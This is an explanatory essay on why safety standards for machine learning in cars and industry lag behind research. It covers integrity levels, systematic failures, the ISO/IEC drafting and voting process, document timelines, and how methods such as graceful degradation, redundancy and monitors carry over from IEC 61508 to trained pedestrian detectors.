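# Why safety standards for machine learning lag behind research, and what they borrow from established safety engineering

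## Safety standards and machine learning: the basic terms

A safety standard is a document in which the members of a standards body agree what a developer must do or show before a system counts as acceptably safe. Such standards cover car brakes, railway signals and emergency shut-down systems in chemical plants, and the committees that drafted them had electronics and hand-written software in mind. A machine-learning program instead gets its behaviour from training on examples. As such programs move into cars, aircraft and factories, committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and other bodies are writing standards for them. These committees draw on machine-learning research, much of it unsettled, and on transferred practice, meaning safety methods carried over from earlier technology.

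### Hazard, risk and integrity levels

Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI researchers often treat "hazard" and "risk" as the same thing. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, while risk also includes how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A car's failure to notice a person on a crossing is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often this happens and how fast the car is going.

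The IEC's overview of functional safety (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. It defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Someone therefore has to judge which risks society accepts before the engineering can start.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job correctly, including when something fails. It covers an automatic brake, which needs a control system to work, but not a padded bumper. In an example from the IEC, the safety function is to open a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, which prevents a rupture. A separate requirement, the safety integrity level (SIL), sets how dependably the function must work on a scale from 1 to 4. Each level covers a tenfold band of risk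 reduction, from a factor of 10 to 100 at SIL 1 up to a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. If a plant without protection would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function that cuts the risk 80-fold would reduce that to about once in 800 years, but would not make the accident less deadly.

Carmakers use a related scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. It comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes the level as a degree of rigour, with higher grades requiring stricter testing and documentation. Engineers grade each hazard, then apply that grade to the safety goal that addresses it and to every requirement derived from that goal. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), an account of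 the safety work behind a BMW system, applies the scale to a lane-keeping function. A violent steering movement would overpower a driver even with both hands on the wheel, so the device that limits steering force needs ASIL D. A gentle drift out of the lane usually falls outside the scale, since the driver can correct it.

### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance, as when a contact corrodes or radiation disrupts a component. With enough identical parts in service, engineers can measure the failure rate per hour and duplicate the parts that fail too often. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a maximum target of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles, or one failure in 100 million hours, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft.

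A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or development. The fault lies dormant until certain conditions occur, and then it causes a failure every time they do. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety-Related Systems Failures* lists triggers such as a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and wrong readings from a sensor. Duplicating the part does little to prevent the failure, because the copy has the same fault.

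Software failures are all systematic, because a program does not wear out, though the chip it runs on can fail at random. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. She quotes ISO 26262, under which the cause of such a failure "can only be eliminated by a change of the design", the documentation or something comparable.

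Nobody can look up a failure rate for a design mistake, so standards prescribe methods to counter systematic failures. A method table lists development and test techniques and shows how strongly the standard recommends each one at each integrity level. In the ISO 26262 table for handling software errors, graceful degradation (giving up some functions to keep the essential ones) is the only highly recommended technique at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended. These tables address failures indirectly, on the reasoning that a team that applies the techniques should make fewer mistakes and catch more of them.

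Some evidence suggests that mistakes of this kind matter most. IEC's overview reproduces a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents in which control systems failed. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, in later changes in 20%, in design and implementation in 15%, in operation and maintenance in 15%, and in installation in 6%. In more than 60% of the incidents, then, the primary cause was present before the system entered service. The sample is small and covers only chemical plant, petroleum plant and machinery. Still, IEC gives the importance of systematic failures as the reason for having integrity levels.

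The methods fit into a plan of work that engineers call the V-model. A team works down the left arm of the V by refining a broad requirement, such as "the car shall brake for obstacles in its path", into an architecture, then separate units, then code. The team works up the right arm by testing each unit, then the units together, then the whole vehicle, each against the specification at the same level on the left. Salay and colleagues point out that this process assumes somebody has fully specified what each component does, so that every refinement can be checked. When that holds, an assessor can trace code back to its design, to a safety requirement, and finally to the hazard it helps to prevent.

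### A pedestrian detector

In a car's pedestrian detector, a camera delivers images, a neural network marks the areas that show people, and the braking software acts on the marks. Werling and colleagues give a plausible requirement for such a function, which is to find any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. They concede that current perception systems cannot meet this with "probability 1". Developers can improve the system, but intensive testing will always find cases that violate the requirement.

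To train a model to recognise pedestrians, developers collect images, people label them, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights inside the network until its outputs match most of the labels. The model's behaviour therefore comes from these examples rather than from a programmer's description of a pedestrian, and the examples can never include every scene the car will meet. The trained model still makes some errors, even on test images. Retraining also changes its behaviour. Salay and colleagues note that training twice on the same images can produce two different models, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

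Developers estimate the error rate by running the model on images that they kept out of training. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, set out what the estimate stands for. The true error of a model h is the probability that its answer h(x) differs from the correct label y, with the pairs (x, y) drawn from the distribution D of all cases:

R(h) = Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [h(x) ≠ y]

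Nobody knows D, so engineers use the share of wrong answers on a finite test set instead. This works only if the test images resemble what the camera records on the road. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) in which a system is meant to work. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, as when a detector trained on dry streets is used in snow. Developers have usually not defined such a domain for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models that many products build on, and Khlaaf argues that this makes the models' risks intractable to evaluate.

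A missed pedestrian is hard to classify as either a random or a systematic failure. Once trained, a detector like this one gives the same answer to the same image, so a miss will recur whenever that image does. This makes the failure look systematic, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) addresses this problem for a sign detector. It describes the detector as deterministic and systematic, but models its misses as random failures with a constant probability. The randomness comes from the images, which the paper treats as random draws from the space of possible inputs. This is reasonable, but the resulting probability depends on the images as well as the detector, so it would be different on other streets. Misses could also still occur in succession, and the paper's worst case is a detector that fails consistently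 on a whole sequence of images.

Functional safety under ISO 26262 also leaves a gap, because the standard covers malfunctions, defined as departures from a specification assumed to be safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car driving too fast over potholes. If nobody wrote a requirement that the car should slow down on a bad surface, this is not a malfunction, and no safety measure follows. A detector that misses a person against a low sun is not malfunctioning either. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means protection against harm caused by a system's limits when nothing has failed.

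### Safety cases and assurance from data

Mohseni and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system and dependability as a property of the component. A detector that misses a pedestrian need not cause an injury if a radar detects the same person. The argument for safety therefore has to cover the whole car. It usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. The main claim is that the car is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. Narrower claims support it, for example that the list of hazards is complete, that the braking software meets its ASIL, and that the detector misses few enough people. Each narrower claim rests on test reports, analyses or records from the road.

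Data-driven assurance justifies a system's safety mainly with evidence from training, test and operating data, whereas much of the evidence for a hand-written program comes from inspecting its specification and code. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and law, explains why a trained system needs this approach. The developers' assumptions about the task are partly contained in the training data, and their assumptions about where the system may operate are contained in the test data, so checking them means examining the data. The checking continues while the system is in use, for instance with software that flags images unlike those in the training set.

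A calculation by Werling and colleagues gives an idea of such evidence. A car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials is not perfect, so the estimate adds one to the misses and two to the trials, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss:

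p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A team that tested only the car as a whole would need a hundred times as many encounters, about 100,000 without a failed stop, to reach the same figure. The smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently. Fog that blinds the camera and the lidar together would break that assumption, and the true figure could then be far worse.

### What the documents can require

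Standards are voluntary by default. A company follows one because customers ask for it, because a contract specifies it, or because it offers a defence if something goes wrong. The IEC observes that safety regulators use international standards as the basis of what is reasonable, or "accepted good practice", so ignoring them is risky even where no statute mentions them. EU law goes further by giving legal effect to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies and cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is then presumed to have met the matching legal duty.

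Many numbered documents that people call standards have a lower status. In their joint directives for technical work, ISO/IEC (2026) distinguish the types as follows, where "members" means the national bodies that participate in the committee concerned.

| Document | When a committee uses it | Requirements? | Vote to publish | Review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | To inform, for example on the state of the art | None allowed | Simple majority of members voting | First review within five years |
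| Publicly available specification | Urgent market need | Allowed | Simple majority of members voting | Conversion or withdrawal within six years |
| Technical specification | Subject still under development | Allowed | Two-thirds of members voting | First review within five years |
| International standard | Full agreement sought | Allowed | Two-thirds of members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes against | First review within five years |

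In a circular to its committees, ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date the new directives take effect, though the same types of document existed before. A document's type matters a good deal for machine learning. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are full international standards. ISO/IEC TR 5469 of 2024, which addresses functional safety and AI systems by name, is a technical report, so a developer can neither comply with it nor violate it. ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, is a publicly available specification, and it will lapse unless a committee converts it into another type of document.

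### The claim of 2024

Ullrich and colleagues offer an explanation for this. Standards for safety methods, they write, usually rest on the corresponding safety research and on known approaches that committees transfer from elsewhere. For AI, many of the research questions are still open, including some fundamental ones. Data-driven assurance, which they consider necessary whatever method a developer chooses, is still relatively uncommon in safety standards. The performance of AI systems is also improving so quickly that committees feel pressed to write the standards while the research is still under way.

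The claim deserves some caution. It comes from advocates of data-driven assurance, who admit that their definition of it is broad and needs refinement. How uncommon it looks depends on what one counts, since ISO 26262 already calls for tests, and tests produce data. Their survey also concentrates on automated driving and describes the situation in 2024. They list 102 standards then in preparation, but the drafts are not public, so they had to judge the likely content from titles and related publications. If the old methods still worked on a trained model, a committee could also do well with transferred practice alone, and the open research questions would matter much less than these advocates suppose.

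## How a standard is made and where the delay arises

Ullrich and colleagues attribute the state of AI safety standards to open research questions. Standards would take years even if those questions were settled, because ISO and IEC put every document through a series of drafts, comments and votes. Knowing how a committee spends its time and how long particular documents have taken helps separate the two delays.

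### From proposal to publication

National standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States, hold the votes in ISO and IEC and nominate most of the experts who write the standards. These experts come from companies, universities, test laboratories and government agencies.

Work begins with a new work item proposal, which gives a title, scope and justification. The committee's members vote on it, and several must also promise to supply experts. A working group then writes a working draft, often over many versions. When the text seems mature enough, the committee circulates it as a committee draft, and each national body sends in comments. A comment normally names a clause, explains what is wrong with it and proposes new wording. The working group records its decision on each comment. If too much disagreement remains, it prepares another committee draft.

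ISO (2026) describes the later stages in its August list of standards in process. Once the committee reaches consensus, ISO's central office issues the text as a draft International Standard, also called the enquiry draft. At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve this draft, and then the final draft in a second vote. Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, without sustained opposition from any important group on a substantial issue. A determined minority can therefore delay a text even when it lacks the votes to defeat it.

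The votes are fairly short. The enquiry vote on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Business operational view*, a draft about protecting personal information, lasted 12 weeks, from 7 June to 29 August 2016. The final vote takes eight weeks, according to ISO/IEC's stage codes. In its February list of new work items, ISO (2026) allows 24 months for one project and 36 months for another. The two votes take up about an eighth of the 36-month schedule.

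Most of the remaining time goes into writing and resolving comments. For the draft on personal information, 16 months passed between the end of the enquiry vote and the registration of the final draft in January 2018, about six times as long as the vote itself. This is only one document from another field, so it cannot give a typical figure.

Technical reports, technical specifications and publicly available specifications skip the enquiry stage, and only committee members vote on them. The vote on the final draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023. ISO/IEC published the report on 8 January 2024, just over five weeks after the vote closed.

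When a published standard comes up for review, members can confirm it, withdraw it or start a revision, and a revision goes through much the same stages again.

### The dates so far

In 1996, Bedford, Morgan and Austin called for a standard for neural networks in safety-critical applications. TR 5469 came out almost 28 years later. That gap overstates how slow the committees were, because for much of that time few companies wanted to put neural networks into cars or factories. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a 2018 study of machine learning in the Swedish car industry, Borg, Englund and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 dates from long before deep neural networks mattered for vehicles.

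September 2017, when Salay and colleagues published their analysis of ISO 26262 and machine learning, is a fairer starting point, so the table measures from that month. Its last row covers joint aviation work by SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards.

| Document | Earlier dates | Latest recorded step | Time since September 2017 |
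|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, technical report for any industry | Due June 2023 | Published January 2024 | 6 years 4 months |
| ISO/PAS 8800, publicly available specification for road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Marked for revision February 2026 | 7 years 3 months at publication |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, technical specification in three parts | Registered May 2024 | Comments on the Part 3 committee draft closed April 2026 | 8 years 7 months at this step |
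| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation standard | Committee formed 2019, statement of concerns 2021, taxonomy December 2024 | Target dates of June or December 2026 | 8 years 9 months or 9 years 3 months at the target |

ISO published PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, on 13 December 2024, ahead of its June 2025 due date. On 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication, ISO classed the document as "to be revised". It apparently planned at first to replace the document with two new publicly available specifications, since it lists both as abandoned projects.

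ISO now plans a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, was a preliminary work item in March 2026. Part 2, on general requirements, has a registration date of 7 October 2026. If Part 2 takes 36 months from registration, it will appear in October 2029, about a year before PAS 8800's six-year life ends.

ISO/IEC's TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to set requirements on the subject of TR 5469, with guidance and examples in separate parts. Part 1 entered the work programme on 6 May 2024, four months after TR 5469 came out. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed 23 months later. In an undated proposal for the part with the examples, ISO/IEC states that the scope has not changed from "the original deliverable", which suggests that the committee had to propose the project a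 second time.

### Votes and old editions

The high threshold for approving a standard explains little of this delay. TR 5469 came out seven months late even though it needed only a simple majority. It also could not impose requirements, so members had less reason to fight over it.

The subcommittee on vehicle electronics, which is responsible for PAS 8800, also produced ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO was still preparing ISO 21448 as a publicly available specification when Borg and colleagues wrote in 2018, and it had published the full standard by 2022. The ordinary procedure can therefore bring a new subject to a full standard within a few years, at least when members can agree on what to ask of developers.

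Once a standard is published, its revision cycle becomes a bigger obstacle. Up to five years can pass before the first review, and a revision may then take two or three more. Borg and colleagues note that neural networks needed only about five years from 2010 to match human accuracy at classifying images. Yet ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, takes its definitions of safety, hazard and systematic failure from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard on which ISO 26262 is based.

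A finding can also come too late in a revision cycle to be included. In September 2017 the second edition of ISO 26262 was well advanced, and Borg and colleagues expected it in early 2019. Salay and colleagues' criticism would have required new kinds of rules, which a committee could hardly have drafted and agreed on in about 16 months. In practice, the criticism had to wait for the next edition or a separate document. In 2024, Ullrich and colleagues still listed the 2018 edition as the main standard for car safety.

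### Who can take part

A committee that writes rules for machine learning in safety functions needs people who know both machine learning and safety engineering, and there were few of them. Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners, most of them in safety-critical industries, in July and August 2017. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Sixteen could build a machine-learning solution alone or with guidance, 25 had a basic awareness of the concepts, and eight had no knowledge of the field. Borg and colleagues also cite a NASA report that found a gap in expertise between regulators and engineers. The survey is nine years old, and the number of people with both skills has surely grown.

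The amount of work has also grown. Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 standards in preparation in 2024, about a quarter of them from a single subcommittee, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. This subcommittee shares a working group for TS 22440 with IEC's specialists in functional safety, according to ISO/IEC's proposal for the guidance part. Such a group lets the two kinds of expert correct each other's mistakes early, but it also increases the number of people who have to agree.

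Researchers outside the committees have few chances to help. The drafts are not public, so an outside laboratory cannot try a proposed rule on a real model before the rule is published. BSI has invited comments on new proposals through its website, including ISO's proposal for PAS 8800, but a proposal contains a scope and a statement of purpose, not the clauses a researcher would want to test. National bodies usually open the text to public comment at the enquiry stage, but technical specifications and publicly available specifications skip that stage. Even after publication, ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172 pages of PAS 8800.

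Closed drafts probably do not slow down a first edition. With fewer readers, the committee receives fewer comments and finishes sooner. But if outsiders discover a mistake only after publication, the correction has to wait for a revision.

### What researchers have studied

A committee also struggles to write a clause about a question that nobody can answer. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with Swedish companies, including car and truck makers, where participants did not know whether ISO 26262 should treat a neural network as a software unit or as a component. They also asked whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, and whether the standard's target rates for hardware would then apply. ISO 26262 calls for complete test coverage of software, which for hand-written code means running every part of the program. No one could say what coverage would be sufficient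 for a network with hundreds of millions of weights.

Some of these questions have long been open. In the introduction to TR 5469, ISO/IEC says there is "limited information" on how to specify, design and verify functionally safe AI systems. Researchers were still working on the comparison with hardware failures in 2025, when *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* modelled a detector's misses as random events. Ullrich and colleagues write that safety research mostly covers simple AI systems, while developers of automated cars combine several large networks or train one network for the entire driving task.

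One possible reason is that researchers have preferred to work on performance. Borg and colleagues believe this, and remark that an impressive application brings more fame than an improved engineering process. Their literature review cannot confirm it because they included only papers about verification, validation or safety analysis. They started with 14 papers and followed references and citations over several rounds until they had 64.

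Twenty-nine of these papers appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly on neural networks for adaptive flight controllers, and 25 between 2013 and 2016, mostly on cars. Only ten appeared outside these two periods. Researchers apparently took up assurance when an industry had an application in mind and dropped it when interest faded. Borg and colleagues recommend that carmakers learn from the aerospace work, which suggests that much of that work had not reached them.

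The review also found that none of the solutions researchers proposed dealt with specifying requirements or with fitting learned components into a larger system, both of which the V-model depends on.

In the survey, practitioners and academics largely agreed on the problems but not on the remedies. Twenty-nine of the 49 respondents called robustness, meaning correct behaviour under bad inputs or difficult conditions, an extremely important challenge. The academic papers mostly proposed mathematical proofs, control theory or probabilistic methods. The respondents preferred simulated test cases, which 18 rated extremely promising, and ranked probabilistic methods last. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. Borg and colleagues recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and 38 of the 49 worked mainly in Europe,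 so the figures may not hold for the whole industry. Still, a committee with similar divisions would struggle to agree on which techniques to recommend in a method table.

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, tried to measure the imbalance. They expected to find more research on using machine learning in safety-critical systems than on ensuring that such systems are safe. They searched 16 conferences and journals in safety, software engineering and machine learning for the years 2015 to 2020, and kept 140 papers. Of these, 38 were about using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems, 36 were about the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 used it to analyse safety, for example by finding patterns in accident records. A few papers belonged to more than one group.

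The near tie between 38 and 36 surprised the researchers. They suspected that many papers on applying machine learning to tasks such as steering a car never mention safety, so a search for safety terms would miss them. They searched two transport conferences for machine-learning terms alone. They found no papers on the safety of systems with learned components in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and only a couple at the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems.

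Part of this large gap may reflect where people publish. Several papers in the main count are about the safety of learned driving functions and appeared at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. The two searches also used different rules, so their totals cannot be added together. The main count is more useful for judging how much material a committee had. It covers 36 papers across 16 venues in six years, an average of six a year. Askarpour and colleagues saw a rise in such papers in 2020 and concluded that their original suspicion would have been correct before that year.

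### Delay as a filter

Borg and colleagues also give a more favourable explanation for the delay. A safety standard collects the best available practices, they write, and this "inevitably results in standards that lag behind the research front". On this view the delay is deliberate and keeps out methods that are not yet proven. Such caution is reasonable because a mistake in a standard can spread through an entire industry, while a company that adopts a faulty method puts only its own products at risk. The lower-status documents fit this explanation too, since they let a committee publish something in the meantime.

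However, the procedure is not designed to test methods. National bodies vote on whether to accept a text, and a method can pass every stage without experimental evidence that it prevents failures. ISO also published PAS 8800 early and marked it for revision 14 months later, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for proven methods. Caution also cannot explain why ISO/IEC missed its own deadline for TR 5469, which contains no requirements.

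New methods must be proven before they enter a standard, but the methods already in it continue to apply to trained models without being proven again. Borg and colleagues report that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, both of which ISO 26262 enforces, do not apply to deep neural networks. Despite the delay in standards, carmakers were already selling features that used such networks by 2018, with a safety argument that relied on the human driver to take over in a critical situation.

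## What standards take over from established safety engineering

Most of the methods committees now apply to trained models come from IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Borg and colleagues describe it as a generic standard that several industries have adapted to their own products. Chemical plants use IEC 61511, machine builders use IEC 62061 and carmakers use ISO 26262.

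According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety at first dealt with random hardware failures, because engineers built safety functions from hardware alone. Once they moved these functions into software, design mistakes became the main concern. The software part of IEC 61508 dates from this later period, and its method tables already appear in a draft completed in December 1997 (IEC, 1997). ISO published the car version of the standard in 2011. The first edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, and the second added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

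### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 counts something as a hazard only if it could hurt people through a malfunction of the vehicle system under analysis. In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition, because automation can put drivers in more danger without malfunctioning. For example, a driver who finds automated steering reliable may stop watching the road, and may gradually lose the skill needed to take over. ISO 26262 does require developers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues consider "misuse" too simple a label, since the automation itself changes how people drive.

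ISO kept the definition and dealt with such cases in a separate document, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, a publicly available specification. That version covered foreseeable misuse by drivers and the technical shortcomings of driver-assistance systems, in which a person still supervises the car. The full standard, published in 2022, also covers self-driving cars.

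SOTIF analysis starts from scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing a wet road at dusk. A scenario is hazardous if the car's normal behaviour in it could lead to harm, and known if the developers have identified it. These two distinctions give four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: tests show that the detector misses people against a low sun |
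| Unknown | Area 4: nobody considered a pedestrian with a large umbrella, but the car would stop | Area 3: nobody considered a person in a wheelchair, and the detector would miss them |

Developers reduce area 2 by changing the system or restricting its use. To handle the low sun, they could add a radar or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. They then test again, and if the remaining risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to area 1.

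Developers search for the scenarios they have missed, which make up area 3, by driving on public roads, running simulations and studying accident reports. When they find that the detector misses wheelchair users, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 because the developers now know about it, although the car is as dangerous as before. They cannot measure the size of area 3 directly, so ISO 21448 calls for them to set validation targets that limit how much hazardous behaviour may remain undiscovered. New hazards can also appear after the car goes on sale, for instance when electric scooters become common in a city.

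This scheme suits a trained detector better than the older definition of a hazard because it does not require a departure from a specification. Much of the work is still conventional. Developers identify hazardous events and judge how severe they are and whether someone could control them, much as they do under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 assigns no integrity level to the result.

### Grading a hazard

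Under ISO 26262, engineers derive the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from three ratings: severity of injury (1 to 3), exposure to the driving situation (1 to 4), and difficulty of control (1 to 3). The standard uses a lookup table that is equivalent to adding the ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only normal quality management.

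Suppose a self-driving car in town fails to brake for a pedestrian. The injury could be fatal (3), driving in town is common (4), and nobody is ready to intervene (3), so the hazard gets ASIL D. If an attentive driver is watching, and at least nine in ten drivers could brake in time, the third rating falls to 2 and the hazard gets ASIL C. Only the assumption about the driver lowers the grade, and the complacency that Salay and colleagues describe would undermine that assumption.

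The grade does not depend on how developers build the detector. ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that a system needs the same level of functional safety whether or not it contains AI. This is sensible, since a pedestrian suffers the same injury either way. But the grade also determines the development methods, which the committees chose for hand-written programs.

### A method table at ASIL C and D

Part 6 of ISO 26262, on software, contains tables of such methods. The table below, from the 2011 edition, covers what software should do after it detects an error. According to Salay and colleagues, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

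| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Static recovery, such as returning to an earlier state | + | + | + | + |
| 1b. Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c. Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| 1d. Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

A team with an ASIL C function reads down the third column. The letters after the number mark the techniques as alternatives, so the team can choose a suitable combination. It should prefer the highly recommended entry, graceful degradation, and must explain its choice. For example, when dirt partly covers the pedestrian detector's camera, the car could slow down and stop changing lanes by itself but keep its emergency brake available. An assessor would check that the design contains this reduced mode and that the team tested it.

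At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended. For example, a team can build two separate paths from sensor to decision and compare their results. The team can leave this technique out if it justifies the omission, so Salay and colleagues slightly overstate the rule when they write that an ASIL D item would "require" it.

The table also shows how directly ISO borrowed from IEC 61508. The 1997 draft recommends graceful degradation at safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4, the same pattern as in the car standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), a reissue of the IEC's catalogue of techniques from 2000, illustrates the method with a computer that stops logging errors so that it can keep controlling a machine. The catalogue's sources for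 the method date from 1978 and 1987, and the older one is about Space Shuttle software.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 goes through the IEC 61508 software tables row by row and notes how each technique might apply to AI. It suggests graceful degradation when a model's output becomes less certain. The Space Shuttle's computers could detect a failed component, but a pedestrian detector that misses someone may report high certainty that the road is clear. Graceful degradation therefore works only if developers can trust the model's certainty estimates.

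### Redundancy, monitors and traceability

Redundancy raises a similar problem. Because copying a program also copies its mistakes, IEC 61508 recommends diverse versions, written separately for the same task. The equivalent for trained models is to train several different networks and combine their outputs by voting. Salay and colleagues suggest redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement reveals a possible miss. ISO/IEC likewise advise engineers to vary the training data as well as the software. But in their example of a car camera, they still ask what diversity means for deep learning and how a developer can ensure enough of it. If every training set contains few wheelchair users, all the networks may miss the same person, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the error.

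An independent monitor, which checks another component's output and intervenes if it is unsafe, avoids some of this difficulty. Engineers can write the monitor as a conventional program and verify it with conventional methods, even if nobody can verify the network it checks. Salay and colleagues mention a "safety envelope", a set of behaviours known to be safe, from which the learned component may choose. This works well for limits on steering force or speed, where engineers can specify what is safe. It works less well for a missed pedestrian, because a monitor can detect that mistake only if it can detect the pedestrian independently.

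A human can also act as the monitor, though ISO/IEC warn that this may add risk. In their example, an automated car is driving slowly because of black ice. The driver, who has not noticed the ice, cannot understand why the car is going slowly and takes over.

ISO/IEC consider most traceability links, which connect safety requirements with design, code and tests, applicable to AI, but see a problem with the highest-level requirements. A team can set the goal of detecting all pedestrians on the road without being able to list everyone it covers, such as a person in a wheelchair, to use ISO/IEC's example. They also point to standards for detecting people near machines, which solve this problem with a physical requirement that a certain number of pixels or measurements return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever software is used. This requirement can be tested, though a developer must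 still show that meeting it means detecting people.

### IEC 61508 and its supposed ban on AI

The IEC 61508 table that lists graceful degradation also has a row called "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The 1997 draft gives it no recommendation either way at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Engineers have often read this as a judgement on AI in general. Radlak and colleagues write that IEC 61508 explicitly recommends against using AI algorithms. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, gives the same reading of the 2010 edition.

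The catalogue describes the technique much more narrowly, as AI-based systems that forecast faults by calculating trends, correct faults, and support maintenance and supervision while the equipment runs. These systems may use rules that engineers derive from the specification. The entry cites a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason with hand-written rules. A neural network that detects pedestrians does not correct faults in other software, and nobody writes its rules by hand.

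Dynamic reconfiguration, which moves software onto the remaining hardware after a failure, has the same grades in the 1997 draft. The reason may be that both techniques change a system after the assessors have examined it, although the table lists no reasons. A team may still use a technique graded "not recommended" if it records its reasons during safety planning and agrees them with the assessor.

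So the entry neither prohibits nor permits trained detectors. A detector that performs a safety function must still meet the rest of the standard, including its tables on specification, coding and testing. The broader reading also has some support outside IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, though it names none at that point. The railway software standard EN 50716 has a table entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page for a planned amendment, indicates that the drafters want to clarify that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions, and to add examples of acceptable uses outside safety-critical areas.

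### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC mark the fault-correction entry as under review for a future edition of IEC 61508. TR 5469 proposes that engineers instead classify each use of AI by its role in the system and by how far existing standards can deal with the technology.

Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review entirely with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no such methods are known.

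The class applies to each part of a system separately. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations can be Class I, because reviewers can examine them like any other code, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned model can also be Class I if it is simple enough that engineers can extract, understand and verify its parameters, and so treat the result as ordinary engineering knowledge.

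The usage level describes the role. The definitions below follow TR 5469, with examples added from a car:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | A network whose output triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses worn sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates part of the braking logic |
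| B2 | Used only in development, for a function without automated decisions | A tool that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids busy crossings, so that the emergency brake acts less often |
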